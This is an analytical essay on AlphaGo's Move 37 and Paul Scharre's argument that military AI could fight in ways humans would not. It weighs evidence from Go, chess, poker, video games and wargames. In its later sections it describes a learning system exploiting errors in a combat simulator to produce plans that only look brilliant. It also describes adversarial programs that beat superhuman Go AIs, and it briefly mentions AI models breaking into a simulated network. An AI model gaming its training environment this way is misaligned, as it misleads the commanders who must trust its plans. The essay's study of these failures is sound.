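# AlphaGo's Move 37 and Paul Scharre's argument that AI could fight wars in ways humans would not

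## The move and what Scharre argues from it

Move 37 is the thirty-seventh move of the second game of Go between Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, and AlphaGo, a computer program built by DeepMind, Google's AI company in London. AlphaGo played the move in Seoul on 10 March 2016. Professionals watching the game did not understand it at first, and one commentator thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. The move has since become a common example of a machine doing something effective that a person would not have done, and people who write about war now use it too.

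One of them is Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst. He served as an Army Ranger and then worked at the Pentagon, where he led the group that drafted the Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. He later joined the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. He uses Move 37 for quite different purposes in two books, *Army of None* (2018) and *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Only *Four Battlegrounds* uses the move to argue that AI could fight in ways people would not.

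### Go, the match and the move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones do not move once placed, though a player can capture enemy stones by surrounding them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules take minutes to learn, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the number of possible board configurations at about 10^170, more than the number of atoms in the known universe. No computer can check them all, and strong players rely heavily on intuition. For decades the best programs played only as well as human amateurs.

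AlphaGo learned first from the games of human experts and then from playing against versions of itself. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. Lee was a much stronger opponent. Scharre calls him the top-ranked player in the world, while Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* puts him among the top three. The five games ran from 9 to 15 March 2016. AlphaGo won all but the fourth, and every game ended in a resignation, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

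In game two AlphaGo played black. With a fight unfinished in one corner, it placed a stone far away, in a fairly empty area on the right side of the board. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it towards the edge. The attacker gives the opponent territory along the edge in exchange for a wall of stones facing the centre. Players normally make this exchange from the fourth line in, against a stone on the third, because the strip they give away is then narrow. AlphaGo made it from the fifth line, which offers the opponent an extra row along the side. Players were conventionally taught that this gave away too much.

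Fan Hui, who was watching, was surprised too, and then came to admire the move. "It's not a human move," he said. Accounts of Lee's reaction differ. Scharre writes that Lee was so taken aback that he got up and left the room, and RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo beat a Go world champion* also describes him walking out after the move. In other accounts, he was already away from the board when AlphaGo played it. Lee certainly thought for a long time before replying (fifteen minutes, by Scharre's account), and he resigned after 211 moves.

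Nearly every retelling includes AlphaGo's estimate that the chance of a human playing the move was 1 in 10,000. The estimate came from its policy network, which gives each legal move a probability and was first trained on human games. In 2018 Scharre described this training data as 30 million games, but in 2023 he described it as 30 million moves, which is correct. At the roughly 150 moves per game that he gives elsewhere, that is about 200,000 games.

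The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how unexpected the move was, not how good it was. When AlphaGo chose it, the board held at most 36 stones, so at least 325 points were empty. A professional would seriously consider only a few of them. The chance of a human playing on most of the others is also tiny, usually because a stone there would be bad. The evidence that the move was good comes from the judgement of players like Fan Hui and from the result, though the result is weak evidence about one move out of 211. Google DeepMind gives the same odds for Move 78, which helped Lee win game four, so a human could also find a strong move that humans would almost never play.

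### What the 2018 book does with it

The main passage in *Army of None* comes in a chapter on home-made armed robots, where Scharre asks whether an amateur could build an autonomous weapon in a garage. Such a weapon has to move through its surroundings, pick out the right target and attack it. Hobbyists had already put guns on drones, and cheap drones could already fly themselves, so the remaining problem was recognising the target. Scharre then watched a small research team send out a drone that found a crashed helicopter on its own. It used a deep neural network, a program that learns from large amounts of data instead of following hand-written rules.

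Scharre uses AlphaGo to explain how such networks learn. He tells the story of Move 37, but then writes that "the way DeepMind trained AlphaGo is what really matters." Nobody had programmed in rules for winning. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started with no human games and, within three days of self-play, could win 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Each such system is narrow (AlphaGo cannot drive a car or make coffee), but the training methods carry over to other tasks, and they are free. The helicopter researcher told Scharre that he had got his starting network from the internet. Scharre's worry in this chapter is that dangerous tools will spread, and his argument would stand without Move 37.

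Scharre returns to the move on page 150, in a discussion of trust and testing. He argues that no set of tests can cover every situation a complex system will meet, and that testers can only test what they have thought of. The resulting surprises can be pleasant, like Move 37, or unpleasant, like a nonsensical move he cites that a software bug caused the chess computer Deep Blue to make. In a weapon, the unpleasant kind gets people killed. So in 2018 Scharre treats the unexpectedness of Move 37 mainly as a hazard for engineers and commanders to guard against.

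Two other passages come closer to the later claim without reaching it. The first is about speed. Bradford Tousley, who then directed the office that builds experimental vehicles and aircraft at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, compared automated electronic warfare to AlphaGo playing another AlphaGo "at machine speed", with no human able to respond in time. In the second, much later in the book, Scharre writes that today's AI systems are "smart in different ways" from people, and adds that advanced AI might be too alien for us to recognise as intelligent. This is an early form of the 2023 argument, but he draws no conclusion from it about tactics. Frank Hoffman, a researcher at the US National Defense University, noticed the gap in *Winter Isn't Coming, but HAL's Grandkids Are* (2018). He warned readers not to expect operational concepts or tactical reforms from the book, and wished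 that Scharre had examined the opportunities as rigorously as the ethical concerns.

### The military claim of 2023

Five years later Scharre turned to the opportunities. According to the Center for a New American Security's summary of *Four Battlegrounds*, AI systems are already developing combat tactics "better than any human". In *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, an article he adapted from the book, Scharre (2023) argues more carefully that the ability of AI systems "to fight differently" from people is a major potential advantage in war, and that the armies that gain most from AI will be those that learn to understand and use its "alien forms of cognition". He means that these systems process information and choose actions in ways unlike human thinking.

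Move 37 is Scharre's first example from a game of strategy. It "wasn't just better," he writes. "It was inhuman." He adds that the move was no fluke, since AlphaGo attacks in several parts of the board at once, while people tend to concentrate on one, and it has found opening moves that some experts do not understand. He then reports that AI systems have also played unlike humans in poker, chess, video games and a simulated dogfight.

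Scharre argues that the military would benefit mostly in command and control, the process by which commanders gather information, decide, issue orders and follow how their forces carry them out. In the video games he discusses, both sides have the same units and the same information, so he reasons that a machine that wins does so by processing information and making decisions better. He expects these general abilities to transfer to real combat, but not the particular tactics. He also warns that the systems are brittle, meaning they can fail badly when conditions differ from those they were trained for. He advises the US military to spend more on prototypes, experiments and war games to find out where these systems are strong, and to stop thinking of them as computer versions of a human teammate or copilot.

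Scharre does not lay this out as a formal argument. The following steps are a reconstruction:

1. AlphaGo played a strong move that humans would almost never play.
2. This was no fluke. Learning systems often find strong play that is unlike human play.
3. The abilities behind such play are useful in war.
4. So military AI could devise tactics that people would not.
5. The reasons for those tactics may be opaque to the people who are meant to use them.
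6. So commanders will have to decide whether to act on advice that they do not understand.

The argument depends most on the inference from its third step to its fourth. Scharre lists precision, speed, coordination, situational awareness, resource management, aggressiveness and risk-taking as useful abilities. A machine with these would certainly fight differently, but much of the difference would lie in doing familiar things faster and more exactly than people can. Pilots already know the head-on gunshot used in the dogfight, for example, but their training forbids it because of the risk of collision. Move 37 was different because it took no speed or special precision, and any beginner could have put a stone on that point. Human players lacked the idea, or the willingness to take it seriously.

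The distinction between better execution and new ideas matters to an army because a staff that knows its opponent has faster machines can at least plan for speed, but it cannot plan in the same way for an idea it has not had. Scharre has some evidence of machines producing new ideas, mostly from board games, and he quotes a professional StarCraft II player who faced strategies he had not thought of. Scharre has more evidence of superior execution. A reader can accept his whole list of abilities without accepting that AI will invent tactics the way AlphaGo found Move 37.

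The claim that some machine play stays obscure also needs its own support, because a move can be novel without being obscure. Fan Hui had never seen a human play Move 37, but he soon saw its merit. Scharre supports the claim with AlphaGo's openings and the general difficulty of trusting a system "whose long-term plan is unknown". He expects armies to accept a machine with quick reflexes much more readily than one with a mysterious plan, which seems right. His conclusion is more tentative than the reconstruction, since he says only that leaders *may* face this choice as AI takes on more of the planning.

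Keith Dear, a Royal Air Force intelligence officer, had already raised the problem in *The Economist*'s article *Artificial intelligence is changing every aspect of war* (2019). He asked what happens when an AI calculates many moves further ahead than people can and recommends a course of action "that we don't understand".

### The Chinese workshop

Chinese officers began drawing military lessons from the match within weeks. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) usually studies other countries' wars, but in *Battlefield Singularity*, Elsa Kania (2017), a specialist on the Chinese military, observed that a game had more influence on its early thinking about AI. She traced this influence to several high-level meetings. The best documented is a workshop on what the Lee match meant for military command and decision-making. The journal *China Military Science* published a summary dated 2 April 2016,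 18 days after the last game. The participants came from the Academy of Military Science, which directly advises China's Central Military Commission, and from two military universities.

*The Economist* mentioned the workshop and immediately quoted Kania as saying that one lesson of AlphaGo's victories was that a machine could devise better "tactics and stratagems" than a person playing the same game. A month later, the American Go E-Journal's *Go Spotting* (2019) credited that conclusion to the workshop itself. But the words are Kania's, from *Learning Without Fighting* (2019), an article for the newsletter China Brief, where they describe Chinese military strategists in general. They are good evidence of how a close reader understood the PLA's writing on AlphaGo, but weaker evidence of what the workshop's participants agreed on.

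A 2017 commentary in the PLA's newspaper, which Kania quotes, directly compares the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander planning strategy. Other Chinese military authors warned that AI was not all-powerful, and Kania saw "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" in the PLA's discussion.

This is close to Scharre's inference but differs in two ways. As Kania words it, the Chinese lesson is that machine tactics could be *superior*, while Scharre stresses that they would be *different*. The Chinese lesson also relies on a similarity between Go and war, a comparison Scharre mostly avoids by arguing from general abilities. The two readings were not completely independent, since Scharre commented on Kania's report and wrote its preface in November 2017, five months before *Army of None* came out.

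The PLA's interest went beyond seminars. In September 2017, a program called Prophet 1.0, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, beat human teams seven to one at a national war-gaming event. According to Kania in China Brief, AlphaGo seems to have been something of an inspiration for this work. She expected the step from such contests to the battlefield to be hard because real combat is much more complex.

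## Whether the move was beyond human thought

When Scharre calls Move 37 "inhuman", he could mean any of three things. The move was *improbable*, in that human players would almost never have chosen it. It may have been *strong*, giving AlphaGo a better chance of winning than the ordinary alternatives. Or it may have been *unintelligible*, meaning that experts could not make sense of it even with time to study it.

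Scharre's argument starts from the improbability and strength of Move 37. The move was certainly improbable and very likely strong. His later claim, that the people meant to use such tactics may not see the reasons for them, also depends on the tactics being somewhat unintelligible. The evidence that Move 37 was unintelligible is poor, although people did take time to understand it, and a commander may not have that time.

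### How AlphaGo chose its moves

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The version that played Lee had larger networks and more training, but it worked in much the same way.

The policy network generates candidate moves that strong human players would be likely to make. A tree search then explores these candidates by playing out many possible sequences of moves and replies. AlphaGo scores the position at the end of each sequence in two ways, which count equally. The value network estimates who is winning. A cruder program also plays the game to its end, picking each move in about two millionths of a second, and the winner is recorded.

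The search cannot try everything, so it needs a rule for where to look next. At each step of an imagined sequence, it follows the move with the highest Q + u, where

u = c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average score of the sequences that have gone through this move so far. It runs from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), so 0 means an even game.
- P is the probability that the policy network gives the move.
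- N is the number of times the search has tried any move from this position.
- n is the number of times it has tried this particular move.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Silver and colleagues used 5.

The bonus u is therefore large for moves that people like to play and for moves that the search has neglected.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the policy network gives a move a probability of 1 in 10,000 (P = 0.0001), and that the search has tried other moves from the position 100,000 times but never this one. Its bonus is u = 5 × 0.0001 × √100,000, or about 0.16. The move that humans would favour has P = 0.4 and 60,000 visits, and its bonus has shrunk to about 0.01. If the game is even and Q is about 0 for both moves, the unlikely move has the higher total, and the search tries it. If the favourite already had a 60% chance of winning (Q = 0.2), the search would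 not try the unlikely move until it had tried other moves more than 170,000 times.

The bonus halves after the first visit and falls to about 0.0002 after 1,000, so the search then chooses moves almost entirely by Q. Visits therefore concentrate on moves that score well, and when time is up AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

The example takes Q to be 0 for a move the search has not tried. The 2016 paper sets only the running totals to zero, but *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives the starting value of Q explicitly. The example also omits a setting that reshapes the network's probabilities before the search uses them.

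The source of P matters for Scharre's argument. DeepMind had two policy networks, one that imitated humans and one that had gone on to improve through self-play. The second beat the first in more than 80% of their games. Yet AlphaGo as a whole played better when the first supplied P. Silver and colleagues write that this is presumably because humans pick out a more diverse set of promising moves. AlphaGo's search therefore looked first at the moves humans were most likely to play. Move 37 ranked far below those, and AlphaGo played it because its scores in the search outweighed its low P.

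### What 1 in 10,000 measures

The famous odds are the P in this formula. They measure how far a move lies from recorded human play. For the published version of AlphaGo, that record was 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played on KGS, an online Go server, by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. More than a third of these were handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. The odds describe what players like these tend to do, not what Lee Sedol or anyone else is able to think of.

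The mistaken figure of 30 million games in *Army of None* may come from a different part of AlphaGo's training. The value network learned from more than 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play.

A move with odds of 1 in 10,000 is also less rare than it sounds. Suppose that on every turn 100 of the empty points each have that probability, and that the probabilities are accurate. A human would then play one of them on 1% of turns. The KGS games supplied about 184 positions each, so a move with these odds would occur once or twice a game. Most such moves would be slips or experiments. Move 37 was unusual because a deep search ranked it first despite those odds.

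Such odds are not a sign of non-human thought, since Lee himself played Move 78, which Google DeepMind calls "just as unlikely and inventive".

In a post after the match, Google wrote that AlphaGo finds solutions that humans "either have been trained not to play or would not consider". Move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line, seems to belong to the first group. Players knew the shape of the move, had a rule against it, and could explain why. To appreciate Move 37, they had to accept an exception to that rule, which can be hard for an expert but does not require a new kind of mind.

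### How strong it was

AlphaGo played the move because its own search favoured it. This is better evidence that the move was good than the result of the game, which also depended on the other 210 moves. But AlphaGo's evaluation of its own play was far from perfect. It lost game four, and AlphaGo Zero proved far stronger. On the rating scale that Silver and colleagues used for the later programs, the version that played Lee rated 3,739 and the best version of AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger side wins about 75% of the time.

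A program of that strength could compare Move 37 with the alternatives and measure how much better or worse it was. Expert opinion and AlphaGo's search make it likely that the move was good, but they don't show whether it was much better than the next best move or only slightly better. People usually tell the story as if the difference were large.

AlphaGo's training explains some of its odd moves. It received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin, so it will choose a 90% chance of winning by half a point over an 80% chance of winning by twenty points. To someone counting territory, this looks like throwing points away. The explanation works best for slack moves by a side that is already ahead, so it may account for only part of Move 37, which came early. Still, a player counting points will rate a move that gives up an extra row along the edge lower than a program estimating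 the chance of a win will. Humans can have the same preference, as when a football team defends a one-goal lead.

### Whether players could understand it

If Fan Hui had found Move 37 unintelligible, he could have respected the result but would have had no grounds for admiring the move itself. He is not fully detached, since he later co-authored the AlphaGo Zero paper. But something similar had happened in one of his informal games against AlphaGo in 2015, when he played a different reply from the one its search had predicted. Silver and colleagues report that he preferred the predicted reply in his commentary afterwards.

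That game also shows how much of AlphaGo's reasoning people can inspect. For a single position, DeepMind could display the policy network's probabilities, the estimated chance of winning after each leading move, the share of the search that each move received, and the sequence of play that AlphaGo expected. A strong player can learn a lot from such a display. If any part of AlphaGo's play is opaque, it is the value network's scoring, because that network outputs only a number and the display does not show why it scores one position higher than another.

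AlphaGo Zero tests how foreign machine play becomes when no human has shaped it. Over 4.9 million games against itself, it rediscovered corner sequences that human professionals use, along with standard ideas about openings, territory and influence, so a good deal of human Go knowledge is not just custom. But it came to prefer corner sequences that nobody had known, and it learned late in training to handle ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted the experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played much worse. They concluded that AlphaGo Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play". This supports Scharre's claim that Move 37 was no fluke, but it does not show that people cannot follow such play.

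The best evidence that they can comes from how professionals played afterwards. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. It used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to find the best move in each position, and measured how much the human's choice reduced the chance of winning. The quality of play was fairly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017.

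The study counted a move as novel if it was the first in its game to produce a sequence that no earlier game in the data contained. Before AI, novel moves were worse than other moves by about 0.61 percentage points of winning chance, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.09 points. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel ones by about 1.1. These amounts are small for a single move but can add up over a game.

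Professionals seem to have absorbed some of the ideas behind the machines' moves, because memorising those moves can explain only part of their improvement. Shin and colleagues found that even the human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total, got better. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Professionals also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's line.

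The study compares play before and after a date, so other changes in the game could have contributed to the improvement, and Shin and colleagues do not settle how it came about. They also measure the quality of play by KataGo's evaluations. Even so, it is hard to see how play could improve this much in unfamiliar positions if human players could not grasp the machines' ideas. Shin and colleagues quote Lee himself, who took AlphaGo's style as a sign that "I must study Go more".

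In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach a machine's ideas directly to people. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess, and picked chess positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters worked through 36 to 48 puzzles each. The researchers tested them before and after they studied the lines AlphaZero would play.

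| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but the evidence is weak. The percentages fit rounds of 12 or 16 puzzles, which would make the fourth player's gain a single puzzle. There was no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Three of the four still missed more than half the puzzles after the lesson, and the paper includes a case in which the teaching failed. So some of AlphaZero's knowledge can be taught to very strong players, slowly and in part. Schut and colleagues cite Move 37 as an example of knowledge that a machine had and people lacked. That is a fair description, but it doesn't mean people were unable to acquire that knowledge.

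Research on what happens inside these programs gives better support for Scharre's phrase "alien forms of cognition". In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. They call what they found in the deeper layers "alien representations". A less dramatic explanation is that these layers have to produce a move, which may no longer require the labels that people put on positions. Either way, people can sometimes make sense of a move that a machine reached by a process unlike human thought. Scharre's phrase describes the process, but whether people can use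 the machine's advice depends more on whether they can make sense of the move.

### Understanding that comes too late

The best case for Scharre is about timing. Fan Hui was a spectator with nothing to decide. Professional players had years to absorb ideas from the machines' play and could evaluate any position with programs at home. The grandmasters had AlphaZero's lines in front of them. A Go position also stays the same, so people can analyse Move 37 for as long as they like.

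Lee had to answer Move 37 with his clock running. An enemy facing an AI-planned operation would likewise have to work out the purpose of a strange action before its effects arrived. A commander whose own system proposed such an operation would have to decide whether to approve it. Most moves that a human would be as unlikely to play as Move 37 are mistakes, so anyone approving it in advance would have needed a way to distinguish it from a blunder without the expert praise that came later.

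So the claim about opacity holds up in a weaker form: people may not understand the reasons for a machine's tactic by the time they have to act on it. This can be true even if the machine's thinking isn't alien. A club player with a minute left on the clock may not have time to work out why a human grandmaster suggested a move.

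## Whether skill in games carries over to war

A commander has no reason to puzzle over a machine's plan unless the machine is good at war. Scharre thinks AI could be, because AI systems have beaten people at many games besides Go by using abilities that are also useful in combat. But they won most of those games more through speed and precision than through ideas like Move 37, and war provides only some of the conditions in which they learned.

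### Where the advantage came from

The chess program AlphaZero comes closest to repeating Move 37. Scharre describes how it gives up pieces early, for no immediate gain, to open the way for a later attack on the king. Any player could make the same sacrifice, since it doesn't require quick reflexes. Chess players had sacrificed pieces for centuries, so what was new was how highly AlphaZero rated the positions it got in return.

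The poker program Libratus combined a new idea with calculation that people cannot match. It sometimes bet twenty times the amount already in the pot, which a human can copy. But Daniel McAulay, one of the players it beat, said that it also divided its bets among three, four or five sizes, which no human could do. Each size needs its own mixture of strong hands and bluffs, because a player who bets big only with strong hands reveals when they have one.

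In Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map, execution mattered most. OpenAI Five, a team of five AI players, won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games. OpenAI delayed the team's reactions by 200 milliseconds to match a human's, but it still countered attacks faster than people could, and its players coordinated their attacks so that they wasted no damage. The team also used tactics that humans could adopt, such as attacking constantly and moving characters around the map more often.

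AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, is harder to classify. It used strategies that were new to one professional player. But another, Grzegorz Komincz, realised from playing against it how much his own play relied on forcing opponents into mistakes.

DARPA's AlphaDogfight competition is a clear example of AI's precision. It matched an agent built by Heron Systems against an experienced fighter pilot in a simulator. Scharre writes that the agent won 15–0, though the score was widely reported as 5–0. The agent had taught itself the head-on gunshot that pilots' training forbids, and one fighter pilot called its split-second aim "almost impossible" for a human.

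The pattern may arise because precise aim doesn't matter in Go. AlphaGo could beat Lee only by choosing better moves, whereas a program in a dogfight or a video game can also win by aiming better. Learning systems often adopt whichever way of winning is easiest to find. Scharre notes that the StarCraft and Dota programs relied on their skill in small fights, perhaps at the expense of long-term planning. War also offers many chances to win through speed and accuracy, so a military AI might never need to find an unexpected strategy like Move 37. Planning a campaign is more like Go, though, because a human staff could give the same orders as an AI if it thought of them.

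### Rules that change

Scharre concedes that only a program's general abilities would carry over from a game to war, not its algorithms or tactics. OpenAI Five shows how hard it is to separate those abilities from the rest. In one match, OpenAI let the audience choose the AI team's characters, and the audience chose badly. The program kept using its usual tactics, which did not suit those characters, and played poorly. Whenever the game's developer added characters, items or maps, OpenAI's researchers had to adapt the network by hand, a procedure they called "surgery", because retraining it from scratch would have taken too much time and money.

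An army would therefore have to train a new system for combat, and the games only show how much a system can learn under the right conditions. AlphaGo's conditions were nearly ideal. The rules never changed, both players saw the whole board, and the opponent had to obey the same rules. Every game had an exact result, and practice games were easy to run in large numbers.

In war, equipment often ends up doing a job its designers did not plan for. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology at Cornell, gives the example of the American Patriot system in *Policy Roundtable*, by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues. Patriot was designed to shoot down aircraft and ran for a few hours at a time. In the 1991 Gulf War the US military used it against missiles and left it running for days, which exposed a timing error in the software. On 25 February it missed a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran.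 The correction arrived a day later. Patriot had not learned its behaviour from data, but a system that had would be at least as vulnerable to this kind of failure, and engineers would have more trouble finding the fault.

### Hidden information

Missy Cummings, an engineer then at Duke University, argues in the same roundtable that success at Go and chess is little evidence that AI would do well in war. She calls such games deterministic, meaning that the possible moves are known, however many there are. Computers are good at searching known options but much worse at judgement under the kind of uncertainty that fills war. She points to Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and then generally failed in medicine. She also shows an image-recognition program that mistook road vehicles in unusual poses for a punching bag, a parachute and a bobsled.

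Scharre largely agreed at the time. In his roundtable essay, he accepted that AI systems adapt poorly to unexpected situations and concluded that battlefield decisions would require humans even at the tactical level. But he already thought AI would matter most in command and control, and he cited StarCraft and Dota 2, where players cannot see everything their opponents do.

Stratego has since made that reply much stronger. In this board game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank normally stays hidden until it fights. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. DeepMind (2022) explained that AlphaZero's methods did not transfer easily to Stratego, and that the methods used for poker failed because a Stratego game often lasts hundreds of moves.

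A program called Ataraxos has now beaten Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe how it works. Ataraxos learned by playing 163 million games against itself, with no human games to copy. A separate network then learned to guess an opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. Before each move, Ataraxos does the following:

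1. It uses its guesses to generate many possible versions of the full board.
2. It tries each candidate move on these boards, playing both sides up to 40 moves ahead, and averages its estimates of who is winning.
3. It raises the probability of the moves that did well, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The randomness matters because a predictable player is easy to read.

This took about 1.3 seconds a move. The series lasted three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he was paid extra for each win. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Similar methods have also worked in a faster game. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, by Straka and Schmid, describes an agent that reached first place among more than 5,000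 players of a real-time strategy game with hidden information.

So hidden information alone no longer puts a game beyond what self-play can master. A narrower form of Cummings's argument still holds, because her definition of a deterministic game also covers Stratego. Every hidden piece in Stratego is one of the types in the rulebook, such as a scout or a bomb, but a commander in war may meet a weapon, an ally or a trick that is not on any list.

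Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen (2023) make a deeper version of this objection in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*. They argue that machine learning works by induction, drawing general patterns from many past cases, but that command requires abduction, reasoning from a few facts to the explanation that fits them best. In their view, more data or computing power cannot turn induction into abduction.

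Ataraxos's guesses about hidden pieces look a little like abduction, but the rules supply all the possible explanations. A commander who sees an enemy column stop at a bridge has to think of the explanations as well as choose between them. Scharre concedes much of this for game-playing programs when he warns that they are brittle. Hunter and Bowen were writing about narrow systems, and their objection is less convincing against general-purpose AI models, which can suggest explanations that nobody has listed.

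### Scores and practice games

AlphaGo could learn from wins and losses because the rules of Go determine who has won. But a program also has to win sometimes to learn how. In Generals.io, each side tries to capture the other's general. *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io* explains that a program learning from scratch moves at random at first and almost never captures the general, so it has almost no wins to learn from. The developers avoided this problem by first training their agent on 16,320 human games. Straka and Schmid's agent learned without human games, so the problem can be solved when the game has a clear winner.

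Some military tasks, like games, have a clear measure of success. A fighter shoots down its opponent or does not, and an interceptor hits the missile or misses. Success in a campaign is harder to judge, because a plan that takes a city quickly might kill thousands of civilians or bring another country into the war, and there are no set rules for weighing these results against each other.

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (2022) address this difficulty in *Prediction and Judgment*. They treat AI as a tool that makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. Judgement here means deciding which outcomes matter and how much. Armies at war may lack good data and clear judgement, and an enemy has good reason to attack both. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make people more important in war.

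Scharre can accept most of this, since he wants armies to combine human and machine thinking. But it weakens his inference from winning video games to skill in command, because deciding what counts as winning is a large part of command in a war, and StarCraft II's makers had already done that.

Practice also takes far less time and money in a game. Ataraxos played its 163 million games in a week on 16 processors and cost a few thousand dollars to train. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe Global 21, the largest wargame in the history of the US Naval War College, which took more than 700 people and nine 20-hour days. At that pace, 163 million games would last about four million years. Real wars are rare, and Scharre's roundtable essay warns that armies may therefore lack realistic data, so a system could work perfectly in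 training but fail in wartime.

An army would have to let its AI practise in a computer simulation instead. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which people can build a fast and accurate simulator. Accuracy is harder to achieve than speed. AlphaGo's simulator was completely accurate because it applied the actual rules of Go, but a combat simulator has to rely on estimates of how often missiles hit, how soon ships can rearm and when troops give up.

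A learning system will exploit a mistake in a simulation's estimates as readily as it exploits an enemy's weakness. If the simulated ships rearm too quickly, the system may produce a daring plan that depends on quick rearming. To a staff officer, that plan would look just like Move 37, because no human would have proposed it and the machine rates it highly.

Computer networks are easier to simulate closely because a test network can run the same software as a real one. The UK AI Security Institute reported that AI models could break into a realistic simulated network, though the network had no active defenders (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, December 2026).

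### An enemy who looks for the flaw

Self-play prepares a system to face copies of itself, but it can also prepare it for other opponents in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games have a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and good self-play moves towards it. This helps explain how Ataraxos beat Niemeijer without having studied any human games.

There is no such guarantee in war, because both sides can lose and may share an interest in keeping the fighting limited. Scharre points out that AI agents for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate, have to train on human data, because agents trained only against themselves play differently from the people they need to cooperate with.

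An enemy can also feed a machine false information. In the late 1960s the United States dropped sensors into the jungle to detect North Vietnamese supply convoys, and a computerised surveillance centre could send bombers in response. Slayton recounts that the North Vietnamese could fool the system with empty trucks and use animals to set off the sensors that detected urine.

Even an enemy who keeps to the rules may find a flaw in an AI's play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the program that Shin and colleagues used to judge human play. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. In its best-known attack, the program lets KataGo surround a group of its stones, then surrounds KataGo's surrounding stones. KataGo notices the danger too late. Strong human players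 can learn to win with this attack unaided, and it also works against other top programs. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes Go positions that easily defeat an AI but would lose against relative newcomers.

Defences have only partly worked. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried training KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, training it through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and using a different kind of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat them all. An enemy would find it harder to develop such attacks in war, because an army would keep its system secret, whereas KataGo is free to download. But the researchers had advantages in defending KataGo too, since Go never changes and they knew exactly what they were defending against. Niemeijer's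 20 games against Ataraxos were a far less thorough search for flaws than the one that defeated KataGo.

Research on Nim, a much simpler game, suggests one way such blind spots can arise. Players take turns removing matches from heaps, and mathematicians know the right move in every position. The player to move loses against correct play when the heaps hold 1, 2 and 3 matches, but can win when they hold 1, 2 and 4, so positions that look almost identical can have opposite results. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) reports that learning patterns is not enough to master games like this, and that abstract representations or hybrid methods may help. Military plans can also depend on one detail, such as whether a bridge is still standing.

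### Officers against a machine

The US Marine Corps has arranged a more direct test of AI in wargames. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reports that it is due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there is no overall result yet. Service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply to play online against an AI-controlled enemy, in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. According to the official announcement, the AI, built by the company Strategy Robot, follows no script and adapts its courses of action during the game. Afterwards, players can discuss their decisions with a language model that draws on data from the game.

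A win for the machine would support Scharre's claim about new tactics only if it won with plans the officers had never considered. The organisers would also have to check that those plans did not depend on a mistake in the simulation.

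## What commanders should do with advice they do not understand

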